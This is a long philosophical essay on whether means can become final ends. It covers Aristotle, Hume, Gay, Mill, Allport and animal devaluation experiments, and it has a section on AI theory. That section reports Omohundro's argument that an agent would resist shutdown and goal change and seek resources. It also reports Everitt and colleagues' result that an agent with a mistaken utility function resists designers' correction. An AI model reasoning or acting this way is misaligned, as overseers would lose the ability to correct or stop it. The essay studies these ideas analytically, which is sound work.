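# Whether Final Values Can Arise from Instrumental Ones, and Whether Purposes Have a Source Outside Nature

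## The two questions and the terms they need

People want some things for what they lead to and others for their own sake, and a thing can move from one group to the other over a lifetime. The usual example is the miser, used by John Gay in the eighteenth century and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth. As a young man he wants money because it buys food, a warm room and some protection against bad luck. He saves, gets good at saving, and starts to enjoy watching the sum grow. Thirty years later he sits in the cold and eats badly, because buying coal and meat would reduce the sum. He still knows what money buys, but he no longer wants it for that reason.

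The miser's case raises two questions. The first is whether an agent can come to value for its own sake something it once valued only as a means. The second is whether all purposes come from natural processes such as evolution, learning and habit, or whether some have a source outside nature, such as God or moral truths that would hold whatever creatures wanted. Philosophers have long argued about both questions, mostly separately. Some of the disagreement comes from people using "final", "arise", "source" and "means" in more than one sense.

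### Ends, means and intrinsic value

A thing has *final value* for an agent when the agent values it for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to. Writers on AI usually call this "terminal value", and the term in older books is "final end". A thing has *instrumental value* for an agent when it is a means to something else the agent values. The same thing can have both kinds of value. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarked that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves and also for the sake of happiness. His test for whether we choose something for itself is whether we would still choose it if nothing came of it. If a cautious saver and a miser learned that no shop would ever again accept their coins, the saver would lose interest in the coins, while the miser might go on counting them. The two may have behaved the same way for decades before that, so conduct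 alone is often poor evidence of whether somebody wants a thing as a means or as an end.

"Intrinsic value" is often used as another name for final value. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that this merges two separate contrasts. The contrast between ends and means concerns how we value a thing. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's goodness lies in the thing itself or in something else. Suppose a woman loves playing the piano, and her playing is good only because she enjoys it. Its goodness is then extrinsic, because it depends on something other than the playing. If "extrinsic" meant the same as "instrumental", it would follow, oddly, that she was using the piano as a means to pleasure. On Korsgaard's scheme, the playing can still be an end for her.

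Keepsakes are a good reason to doubt the older view that to value something for its own sake just is to value it for its internal properties. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes this view before turning to its critics. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) uses the example of a keepsake that may matter to us because of its link to a person we love, where we don't want the link as a means to anything further. A chemically identical object from a shop wouldn't replace the keepsake, because it would lack that link.

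Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts Korsgaard's separation but thinks it needs more categories. She imagines Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values the ring for the sake of something else but not for its effects, and Langton reserves the word "instrumental" for value that depends on effects. She wouldn't call the ring an end for Rudolph either, though people who agree about mementos sometimes classify them differently. Her other example is penicillin, which had instrumental value even when nobody valued it, because it had the power to cure infections for millennia before anyone knew of it.

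The miser also appears in Langton's paper, as a man who foolishly values for its own sake something that is good only for what it does. The paper also describes a child who loves a worthless teddy bear for its own sake. Final value, in the sense defined above, is a fact about the agent. Money probably has no intrinsic value, but that doesn't affect whether the miser has come to treat it as an end.

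### Aristotle's regress argument

Aristotle thought that anyone who acts for reasons must want some things for their own sake. He observes that some activities serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever, and our desire, he says, would be "empty and vain". We would have a reason to want each thing only if we had a reason to want the next one, and we would never reach anything we wanted for its own sake.

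A circle of wants would avoid an infinite series but is open to the same complaint. If a man works only in order to eat and eats only in order to work, nothing in the circle gives him a reason to start.

The argument is a good one, but it doesn't prove that there is only one final end, though people sometimes read it that way. Every letter in a postbag has an address, but it doesn't follow that they are all going to the same house. Aristotle moves quickly from "some end" that we desire for its own sake to "the chief good", and a hostile reader could accuse him of this mistaken inference. In his defence, he puts the premise in the conditional, and a few chapters later he says that there may be several ends. He then argues on separate grounds that happiness is the most final of them, since we never choose it for the sake of anything else.

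The argument also doesn't prove that final ends stay the same. It shows that a person's reasons end somewhere at any given time, but they may end somewhere else a year later. Aristotle noticed that the same man will identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Similarly, the young miser's reasons end at comfort and safety, while the old miser's end at money, and both cases are consistent with the argument. Aristotle would say that the old man has the wrong final end, since he held that wealth is merely useful, but this criticism doesn't show that money isn't the man's final end.

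### What "arise" and "source" can mean

When people claim that a final value arose from an instrumental one, they may mean that the earlier value caused the later one. For example, a miser wanted money for its uses for years, and this gave him habits of attention and enjoyment that led him to desire money for itself. This explanation is psychological, and it could be true even if the change was foolish.

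They may instead mean that the earlier value justifies the later one, so that a person could reason without error from "money gets me what I want" to "money is worth having for its own sake". This is much harder to believe, because the premise supports wanting money only as far as money gets a person what they want. On a desert island, where money buys nothing, the premise gives no reason to want it.

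A means may also become part of an end. Langton's definition helps distinguish this case, because an instrument works through its effects and a part does not. For example, practising scales causes a pianist to play better later, while playing the slow movement of a sonata is part of performing it. Perhaps the miser's hoard has become part of the life he thinks of as good. He would then want it as part of that life, rather than for its effects on that life or in isolation from it.

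Suppose a philosopher denies that means can turn into ends, and a psychologist has watched it happen. Both may be right if the philosopher is talking about justification and the psychologist about causes.

"Source" is similarly ambiguous. The source of the miser's purpose could mean its history, such as a hungry childhood, or what makes it worth pursuing. Knowing the history doesn't tell us what makes the purpose worth pursuing, though it may make us suspicious of it. Philosophers who write about the source of value usually mean the second. Korsgaard's *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* contrasts subjectivists, who identify good ends by a psychological state such as pleasure or desire, with objectivists like G. E. Moore, who thought that good ends have a property of intrinsic goodness. Korsgaard opposes both with a rationalist account, and in her Kantian version of it, rational choice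 can make an end good. More recently, *The Natural History of the Good* (Korsgaard 2025) argues that whatever is good must be good for someone. None of these accounts explains how people came to have their ends.

So the question about nature is two questions, one about what caused people to have their purposes and one about what makes those purposes worth having. One theist might hold that God gave human beings the love of justice. Another might hold that evolution gave it to them and that God is the reason justice is worth loving. Fossils and genomes could be strong evidence against the first theist's claim, but it is far less clear how they could be evidence against the claim that God makes justice worth loving.

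### Useful to whom?

The regress argument implies that the miser's kind of story can't explain an agent's first final values. An agent with no ends has no means either, so those values can't have grown out of things it valued as means. They must have come from something else, and for animals the obvious candidate is natural selection.

But selection involves a different kind of usefulness. Children like sugar because ancestors with a taste for sweet food ate more ripe fruit, took in more energy and left more descendants, who inherited the taste. The taste was *useful for selection*, meaning that it tended to spread the genes behind it, whatever the individuals who had it wanted. For a child eating a biscuit, the sweetness is an end. She doesn't want descendants, and she never valued sweetness as a way to get calories. Traits of designs and organisations can be useful for selection too. If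 a family firm's owners take pride in never borrowing, that pride may help the firm outlast its rivals in a bad decade, even if the owners never thought of it as a survival strategy.

This distinction is easy to lose track of. On a purely naturalistic view, as the blogger Malcolm Pollack describes it in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, altruism, love, loyalty and the rest are necessary conditions for reaching the natural "goal" of spreading our genes. The quotation marks around "goal" are his, and they should stay because no one had that goal. In the miser's case, the means and the end belong to one man, who could in principle look back and notice the change. But parental love could have arisen without any parent first valuing a child as a carrier of genes and later for itself. Anyone who calls both cases "an instrumental value turning into a final one" needs to show that they are the same sort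 of event.

### The basic drives

One class of instrumental values gets special attention in the modern debate. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting and improving themselves, guarding their own goals, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

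In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so it has reason to prevent that. If someone alters its goal, its future self will win fewer games, so it has reason to protect the goal. More matter, energy and computing time would let it play more or better chess, so it has reason to get them, and no particular reason to care whom it hurts in doing so. If it can plan well enough, the robot will therefore seek survival and resources for the sake of chess, even though nobody gave it those aims.

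The word "drive" can mislead. In the later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), drives are instrumental subgoals that turn up in a wide variety of systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the term suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel, when it only means that certain things are useful for almost any goal. He notes that filing a tax return is useful for many human goals, yet no one has a drive to do it. Bostrom adds that human beings seem to place some final value on their own survival, whereas an artificial agent might value its survival purely as a means. The same behaviour can thus rest on a final value in one agent and an instrumental value in another, as it does with the old miser and the young one.

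Omohundro allowed some exceptions to the rule that agents guard their goals. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds revenge to its goals, to be taken even when revenge would set back its other goals, and lets its opponents see the change in order to deter them. The agent acquires a new final value because having that value is useful.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper also contains the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. For example, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and, as the essay *General purpose intelligence* also notes, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for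 long. Bostrom's claim is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build.

He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. So a philosopher who believes that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them can accept the thesis, as long as a being could plan brilliantly without being fully rational.

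The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any goal an agent could feasibly work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special twist or defect, and that wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a story about aliens who offer us enormous wealth for every paperclip we make. We'd have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. He argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and that failure made it worse at thinking.

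Yudkowsky insists that all this is description. He isn't praising paperclips or claiming that all moralities are equally good. The weak form is a claim about which designs are possible, not about which ones evolution, markets or laboratories are likely to produce. One could accept it and still believe that natural processes produce only a narrow range of final values.

Nick Land, a British philosopher, connected the two questions in a 2010s blog post called "Against Orthogonality". He claimed that nature has produced final values only by enlarging instrumental ones, that the basic drives are the only real purposes, and that it is hopeless to look outside nature for others. Williams (2013), in e-flux, names Land as the key figure in the revival of accelerationism, a family of views holding that technological or capitalist development should go faster, or that no one can or should restrain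 it. People who want to restrain this development usually appeal to some human end that it ought to serve, but if Land is right, they have no such end to appeal to.

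## The view that reasoning about means cannot produce a new final end

If final values grow out of instrumental ones, as Land claims, some process has to turn one into the other. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Hume think reasoning can't do this. On their view, working out what leads to what can give a person new wants, but each one depends on an older want for its force.

### Hume and Russell on reason

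In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. A merchant uses abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, to add up his accounts with somebody, but only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Reasoning about causes and effects tells us what would bring about something we expect to give us pleasure, and we are then drawn to the cause as well. But if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected won't make us want either. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

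Hume's "passions" include calm desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, as well as violent ones. He thinks people easily mistake calm desires for reason, because calm desires cause little feeling. So if someone claims that cool reflection, with no help from desire, showed them what to live for, he can reply that they mistook a calm desire for reason.

Hume also says that when we will an action as a means to some good, our willing of it is "only secondary", so we must become indifferent to the action once we discover that it wouldn't bring about the good. A passion itself can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about whether something exists or about what causes what. Hume accepts the consequence that it isn't contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole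 world to scratching his finger.

Bertrand Russell put it more bluntly in 1954, when he defined reason as the choice of the right means to an end one wishes to achieve and wrote that it has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* prints this definition as an epigraph and then argues against it.

Hume and Russell claim that no reasoning can supply a final end. A narrower claim is that reasoning *about means* can't supply one. Someone who thinks reason can discover that cruelty is bad must reject the first claim but can accept the second. On that view, we discover this by understanding what cruelty is, which is different from calculating what it leads to.

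### Desire in, desire out

An obvious objection to Hume is that people often deliberate their way to a desire. Thomas Nagel drew a distinction that helps here. "Unmotivated" desires simply come over us, as hunger does, while we arrive at "motivated" desires by decision and after deliberation. Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, a Spanish translation of a 1990 article, tries to make this distinction precise. Wallace points out that most desires fit neither description. Someone whose upbringing gave her a lasting concern for honesty, for example, didn't deliberate her way to it, but it doesn't come over her like thirst either.

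Wallace sorts desires by how we can explain them. A desire is motivated if the person has it because her other attitudes supply reasons for it. In his example, Wotan wants to go shopping for food because he wants to eat and believes there is no food in the house. Wotan's hunger can also be explained, but the lack of food in his body is its cause, not his reason for it.

According to Wallace, Humeans are committed to what he calls the "desire-out, desire-in" principle, the principle that whenever reasoning gives someone a desire, the reasoning can be traced back to a desire they already had. A desire to go shopping, for example, might trace back to a desire to eat. Rationalists such as Nagel think the reasoning sometimes starts with a belief instead. On one reading of Nagel that Wallace offers, a person can go straight from "this would relieve someone's pain" to "this is worth doing", and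 so come to want to do it, without already wanting to relieve pain.

Wallace quotes Michael Smith's argument for the principle. A motivated desire is one that a person has for a reason, and having a reason involves having a goal. A belief is supposed to match the world, but having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to match. Such a state is a desire, so whatever motivates a desire must itself be a desire. But a rationalist has little cause to grant that having a reason always involves already having a goal. Nagel thinks that another person's pain can be the reason. Smith's weaker claim, that some desire is present whenever a person acts, is easier to defend, but Wallace, who sides with the rationalists, points out that it doesn't explain how the desire arose.

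Even if the Humeans are right, the "desire-out, desire-in" principle doesn't establish the narrow claim that reasoning about means cannot produce a new final end. A lonely widower who wants something to care about might think it over, take up pigeons, and a year later love them for themselves. The principle permits this, because his new final desire arose from an earlier desire. To establish the narrow claim, Humeans need a further premise about the kind of value that reasoning about means passes on.

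### What a ticket is worth

A numerical example illustrates the premise. Suppose a concert is worth 100 to a music lover, on the scale she uses to compare her options. She can't get in without a ticket, and with one she has a 0.9 chance of attending, since she might fall ill or miss her train. The ticket is then worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 to her. If the orchestra cancels and gives no refunds, her chance of attending falls to 0, and so does the value of the ticket. If the concert goes ahead but she no longer likes the composer, the concert is worth 0 to her, so the ticket is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0.

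More generally:

value of a means = (chance of the end with it − chance without it) × value of the end

If a friend has a 0.3 chance of getting her in free, the ticket is worth only (0.9 − 0.3) × 100 = 60. Longer chains work the same way. Without the friend, a taxi that gives her an even chance of reaching the box office before it closes is worth half of the ticket's 90, or 45, before the fare. Each of these values is a fraction of the concert's 100, so if the concert were worth nothing to her, the ticket and the taxi would be worth nothing too.

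For the ticket to be a final end, it would need some value that doesn't come from this multiplication. If we call that value *r*, the ticket is worth 90 + *r*. A collector of concert tickets might have an *r* of 15 and keep the ticket in an album even after the concert is cancelled. But calculation can't produce *r*. If the music lover learns that the trains are more reliable than she thought, the 0.9 may rise to 0.95 and the ticket's value to 95, but *r* stays at 0. However many of these calculations she does correctly, they won't give her a reason to want a ticket to a cancelled concert.

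This is the best argument for the narrow claim, and it is hard to fault. Even Schmidtz, who thinks Russell was wrong about ends, agrees about mere means. He imagines Kate, who pursues a career in medicine only for the prestige. If she stops wanting prestige, she no longer has a reason to become a surgeon.

The sums do depend on the assumption that a person who wants to go to the concert and believes she needs a ticket should want the ticket. As Wallace notes, Nagel and Korsgaard have both suggested that Hume tacitly relies on such a norm, and Korsgaard also argues that instrumental reason needs norms for ends. If they are right, the broad claim is doubtful, but the ticket still has an *r* of 0.

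### Fehige on what an end is

The ticket argument depends on our knowing what it is to value something for its own sake. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't, and he asks how much of it holds once we understand what ends are. He argues that ends are a matter of feeling. Roughly, a state of affairs is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and vividly. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking about a tap, because he would be pleased if he pictured them happy.

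Fehige knows that this needs refining. One of his problem cases is Mary, who is thrilled by a piece of news only because it will help her get something else. He wants an account of what people desire for its own sake, so her thrill shouldn't count. The music lover may likewise beam at the envelope with her ticket in it. We can apply Aristotle's test here too, by asking whether the ticket would still please her if the concert were cancelled.

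Fehige builds ends out of feelings because he thinks the alternatives give bad answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a man comes home with an early Rembrandt and his friend asks whether it was wise to buy it. "Yes, I had a tendency to" is a bizarre reply, while "Yes, I had set my heart on it" makes sense. Fehige also rejects the idea, central to Smith's argument, that a desire is a state the world should match. If "should" means only that people with the desire usually try to make the world match it, a desire is again just a tendency. If it means that they would be rational to try, the account is circular for anyone who explains rationality in terms of desire.

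On Fehige's account, the ticket calculation doesn't change *r* because concluding that a ticket would get her into the hall is different from being pleased by the ticket apart from the hall. An argument could cause that pleasure through some quirk of psychology, but it wouldn't be a reason for it.

A drawback of the account is that it ties desire to the capacity to feel. Fehige complains that people who leave out feeling are describing only the kind of desire found in robots or thermostats. By that standard, Omohundro's chess robot has no ends unless it can be pleased. Arguments about ideal agents need a less demanding notion, on which an agent's ends are whatever it ranks outcomes by.

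Under Fehige's definition, reason won't require us to have one end rather than another except where this affects how far we attain our ends. So an instrumentalist can admit that having a certain end might be a good means to something else. If so, an agent could have a reason to give itself a new final end, even though the ticket calculation would never produce one.

### Why an ideal agent would keep its goals

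Omohundro thinks reasoning about means usually wouldn't give an agent a new final end. In his AGI-08 talk, he describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. A robot that plays both chess and checkers needs something like this to decide between them. Omohundro argues that almost all advanced systems will protect this function from change, for the same reason that his chess robot protects its goal.

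Suppose a music lover could press a button and start loving tickets for their own sake. She might get better at finding them, but she might also refuse to let the usher tear one and miss the concert. Pressing the button is not worth the risk, given what she cares about now.

The best-known illustration is a story that Yudkowsky made popular. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he can see that if he took the pill he would want to kill and so would probably do it. He refuses. It would be no use telling him that he'd be quite content with the murders afterwards, because he is judging the murders by the values he has now. (Land later altered the case so that the pill also makes Gandhi far more intelligent.)

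Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up with a discount factor γ, for a total of u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …. Every action specifies both what the agent does to the world and what policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make practically any change to itself at any time.

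The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that always returns 1. To work out whether it should do so, suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and that honest play earns 0.6 a step, which comes to 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6 in all. A constant 1 a step comes to 10. An agent that no longer cares about winning will play badly, so suppose that by the *original* function its play after the change earns only 0.1 a step, or 1 in all. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the three types of agent in the paper differ.

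| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the old function | Install the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that its play will change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing that its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent installs the new function. The ignorant agent sees no difference and may install it by accident. Only the realistic agent reasons as Gandhi does.

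Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, then every policy it later switches to will also choose the best actions by that function, in any situation the agent actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of happening, adopting this policy would lower its expected total utility. A better choice is available, and an agent that acts optimally will take it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

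The paper acknowledges that it is nearly a tautology that such agents do well by their original goals. The useful part is the condition: an agent preserves its goals if it foresees what a change would do *and* judges the result by its present utility function. Being clever doesn't guarantee the second. An agent that meets both conditions also preserves bad goals. The paper notes that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist.

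The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, so it doesn't cover Shulman's agent, which becomes vengeful to deter opponents. Opponents behave differently because of the modification, so an agent that judges entirely by its present goals may decide to make it. But the case doesn't refute the ticket argument. Before the change, the agent's reason to make itself want revenge is only as strong as the deterrence it expects, and it has no reason yet to value revenge for its own sake. The new final value comes from the self-modification, which the agent chose as a means.

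### How much the view rules out

Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, complains that the Humean model makes it impossible to criticise or justify the ends we happen to have, or to revise them in the light of a better idea of the good. Hume could reply that some criticism is possible. He says he would stop longing for a fruit if somebody convinced him it didn't taste as good as he supposed. A Humean can also criticise one end for getting in the way of others. But if someone's ends fit together and rest on no mistakes, a Humean has no rational complaint against them, however horrible they are.

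Some Humeans have appealed to higher-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. A smoker, for example, may want not to want cigarettes. Piper asks why the higher desire should have any authority over the lower one if the smoker just happens to have it too. That is a fair question, and it counts against the broad claim that reason has nothing to do with ends. It doesn't affect the narrow claim that reasoning about means cannot produce a new final end, because a critic can hold that reason assesses ends without holding that it does so by treating them as means.

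The narrow claim is also compatible with people getting new final ends all the time, since it denies only that correct reasoning about means is enough to produce them. Everitt and colleagues model changes that an agent chooses knowing what they will do, not changes that somebody else makes to the agent. In their framework, standard learning algorithms don't count as modifying themselves, because the rule by which they learn stays the same even though their responses to a given situation shift with experience.

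The miser never chose to love money for itself. At twenty-five he would have refused a pill that had this effect, for the same reason Gandhi refused his, but the change came too gradually for him ever to face a decision. So Land can accept the ticket argument and still hold that nature turns means into ends, provided he can name a cause other than good reasoning. One possible cause is that real minds have limited computing power. A mind that can't redo the sum every time may remember that the ticket is worth 90 and forget about the concert.

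## The view that means become ends through habit and association

John Gay, an English clergyman (Schneewind 2012, *John Gay*), offered an explanation of the love of money in 1731. People learn that money is good because of what it buys, then forget the reason and remember only that it is good. His explanation appeared in a short dissertation on virtue at the front of William King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*. David Hartley, John Stuart Mill and the psychologist Gordon Allport later gave similar accounts. They were all describing causes, so they could accept the Humean claim that correct reasoning about means never produces a new final end, while holding that habit and association do.

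### Gay's money-lover

Gay was answering Francis Hutcheson, who had pointed out that most people approve of virtue without being able to say why, and that some pursue it even at the expense of their own happiness. Hutcheson concluded that human beings are born with a moral sense and a concern for the public good. Gay accepted the observations but thought that appealing to instincts avoided the problem instead of solving it. He believed that people ultimately act for their own happiness, so he had to explain how anyone could love virtue without thinking of their own happiness. He looked for a simpler case and found one in the love of money, which nobody supposes is inborn.

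In Gay's account, a man notices that money brings many advantages. Because he can picture the future, thinking about these advantages pleases him now, and the idea of having money becomes pleasant. He wants it, works for it, enjoys getting it, and then wants to keep it. At first he connects money to happiness through intermediate steps, such as buying coal and sitting by the fire, but his mind gradually drops these steps and joins the two directly. Money is now what Gay calls "a real End" to him, and the link lasts long after the money has stopped doing him any good.

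Gay thinks the love of fame, reading, building and planting can grow in the same way, and he extends the idea to pains. When two men compete for something, one man's success is the other's loss, so the loser connects his rival's success with his own misery. Years after the competition, it still pains him to hear that the rival has done well in some unrelated business. Gay thinks this is where envy comes from. According to *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, he also explains benevolence by an association between our own happiness and other people's.

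He also says that we pick up many, perhaps most, of these associations from others. A son may inherit his father's vices and political party along with the estate. This poses a difficulty for Land's claim about the origin of final values, because the son may love the party for its own sake without ever having valued it as a means to anything.

The dissertation has an unresolved difficulty. Gay defines an end as something a man pursues for its own sake, and says that only pleasure fits this description. If so, money can't be an end. Perhaps he means that the money-lover wants the pleasure of having money, which he calls "phantastical". But he also says that such people sell their happiness for money, which is hard to explain if they want only pleasure.

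### Hume's hunter and Hartley's vibrations

A few years later, Hume described a change in the opposite direction. In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, he asks why some philosophers ruin their health in search of truths that would be useful to the world, when their conduct shows that they care nothing for the world. He answers that they enjoy using their minds, and that the usefulness of the truth mostly serves to hold their attention.

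He compares them to a rich man who spends hours hunting partridges and pheasants and is pleased to bring home half a dozen birds, though he would ignore ten times the profit in any other business. Yet the man gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, because he considers them useless. He enjoys the hunt only if the birds are fit to eat, even though he isn't hunting for the meat. Similarly, gamblers will give up a sure gain to play but find no pleasure in playing without stakes.

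During the chase, the hunter comes to care about the bird, and he is upset when he misses. Hume thinks that, generally, when we pursue something passionately, we come to care about it, even if our passion was only for the pursuit. Unlike Gay's money-lover, who starts with a use for money and ends up loving it, Hume's hunter starts by loving the activity and, at least until he goes home, comes to care about its target.

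Hartley, a physician, took the idea from Gay. In the preface to *Observations on Man, His Frame, His Duty, and His Expectations*, he writes that about eighteen years earlier he had heard that Gay thought it possible to derive all our intellectual pleasures and pains from association. Hartley sorted these pleasures and pains into six classes: imagination, ambition, self-interest, sympathy, "theopathy" (feelings towards God), and the moral sense. He then tried to derive each class from association.

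In Hartley's physical account of the theory, sensations are vibrations of tiny particles in the brain, and repeated vibrations leave the brain disposed to produce miniature copies of them. Something that often accompanies a sensation can then set off the copy by itself. Hartley thought the miniatures could combine and become as strong as a sensation. This would explain how a miser's love of money can be stronger than his love of a warm room, even if each copy is weaker than the original. The explanation doesn't depend on Hartley's vibrations, which nobody now believes in. Money has gone along with food, warmth, safety and other people's respect, so a little of the pleasure of each could become associated with it.

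Hartley's purposes were religious as much as scientific. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) describes his account of a self that is shaped over time by experiences of happiness and suffering, and that may become aware of a duty to act always out of love. Hartley and Gay used the same process of association to explain both misers and good people.

### Mill on money and virtue

Mill needed the theory to defend utilitarianism. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and his evidence was that people desire it. Critics answered that people also desire virtue. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill agrees that they do, and that some desire it for itself. He even says that a mind is not in the right state unless it loves virtue in this way. But he denies that this makes virtue a second end alongside happiness, because someone who loves virtue for itself desires it as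 *part* of happiness.

Mill's example is money. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people at first want it for what it will buy. Yet the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and it can keep growing while the desires for everything money buys are fading. The owner now considers having money part of a happy life. Mill says much the same about power and fame, except that each also gives some immediate pleasure, which may be natural. He thinks we desire them so strongly mainly because they help us enormously in getting whatever else we want.

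G. E. Moore, in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought Mill plainly contradicted himself. If pleasure is the only thing people desire as an end, they can't also desire money for its own sake. Calling money a part of happiness doesn't help, because Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are not part of anyone's feelings.

Moore is right about the coins. Mill does better when he describes happiness as "a concrete whole" with various ingredients, since owning a fortune could be part of a life in the way that a slow movement is part of a sonata. But if anything a person wants for itself counts as an ingredient of their happiness, the claim that happiness is the only end has much less content. This dispute is about hedonism, so Moore's objection doesn't refute Mill's psychological claim that some people who once wanted money only for its uses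 now want it for itself.

Mill also thinks the process is good on the whole. Without it, he says, life would have too few sources of happiness, because the pleasures we start with are few and don't last. He would tolerate the love of money or power only up to a point, because it can make a person harmful to others, but he wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as far as they can.

### Allport and the retired sailor

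By the 1930s many psychologists traced adult motives back to a few instincts. William McDougall attributed an enthusiasm for collecting bric-a-brac to the parental instinct, and Freud's followers attributed a great deal to sex. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that this confuses where a motive came from with what keeps it going. He called a motive "functionally autonomous" when it grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, just as a tree is no longer fed by the seed it grew from.

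One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and, now a rich banker, still longs for it. Another is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and is absorbed by the subject for life. A third is a young mother who didn't want her baby but looks after it because she fears the neighbours or the law, or hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child, and thirty years later she sticks by him, although he is a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours think she is a fool to help him.

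McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the theory that if skills can turn into motives, a perfected skill, such as walking or getting dressed, should drive us harder and harder, which it doesn't. Allport accepted the point and revised the theory to say that only skills still being learned have this power. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose the urge once the skill is automatic. Scholarship, art and love can last as motives because nobody ever finishes them. The same could be true of the miser's pursuit of money, since the sum can always be larger.

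Allport also collected experiments in which animals kept up a behavior they no longer needed. Rats that had learned a long route to food went on using it for a time even after they had learned a short one. In another study, an experimenter put collodion, an irritating film, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched. A month after the study began, they were still scratching far more than other rats, although a microscope showed no irritation. Some molluscs that burrow with the tide keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides.

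These findings show behaviour outlasting its original cause, but they are too mixed to show much about ends. A mollusc presumably doesn't value burrowing for its own sake. Allport also counts stammers, tics and phobias as autonomous, and people with these conditions usually want to be rid of them. So a motive can be independent of its origin without the person valuing it.

### Taking the end away

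All these accounts suggest testing whether the pursuit continues once the original end is taken away. For example, if the music lover still takes trouble over her ticket after the orchestra has cancelled, that might be a sign of *r*, the value she puts on the ticket apart from the concert.

Psychologists have run a version of this test on rats for decades. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, giving some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Away from the lever, he then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the pellets by making them ill after they ate them. Finally, he let all the rats press the lever again but supplied no pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing led to. The aversion reduced pressing among the rats with 100 rewarded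 presses but made little difference among those with 500.

This looks like the forgetting of reasons that Gay described, with a rough estimate of how long it takes. But the effect is less reliable than Adams's experiment suggests. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues changed the rats' hunger instead of spoiling the food. They trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then fed some of them until they were no longer hungry and tested them without pellets. The well-fed rats pressed as much as before unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. It seems a rat has to learn that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach. In the first two experiments, this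 experience made no difference to rats with a lot of training. In the last one, the rats had more of this experience and pressed less even after long training. So an animal may keep pressing because it hasn't yet learned that the end has lost its value, and what looks like a fixed habit may weaken once it does.

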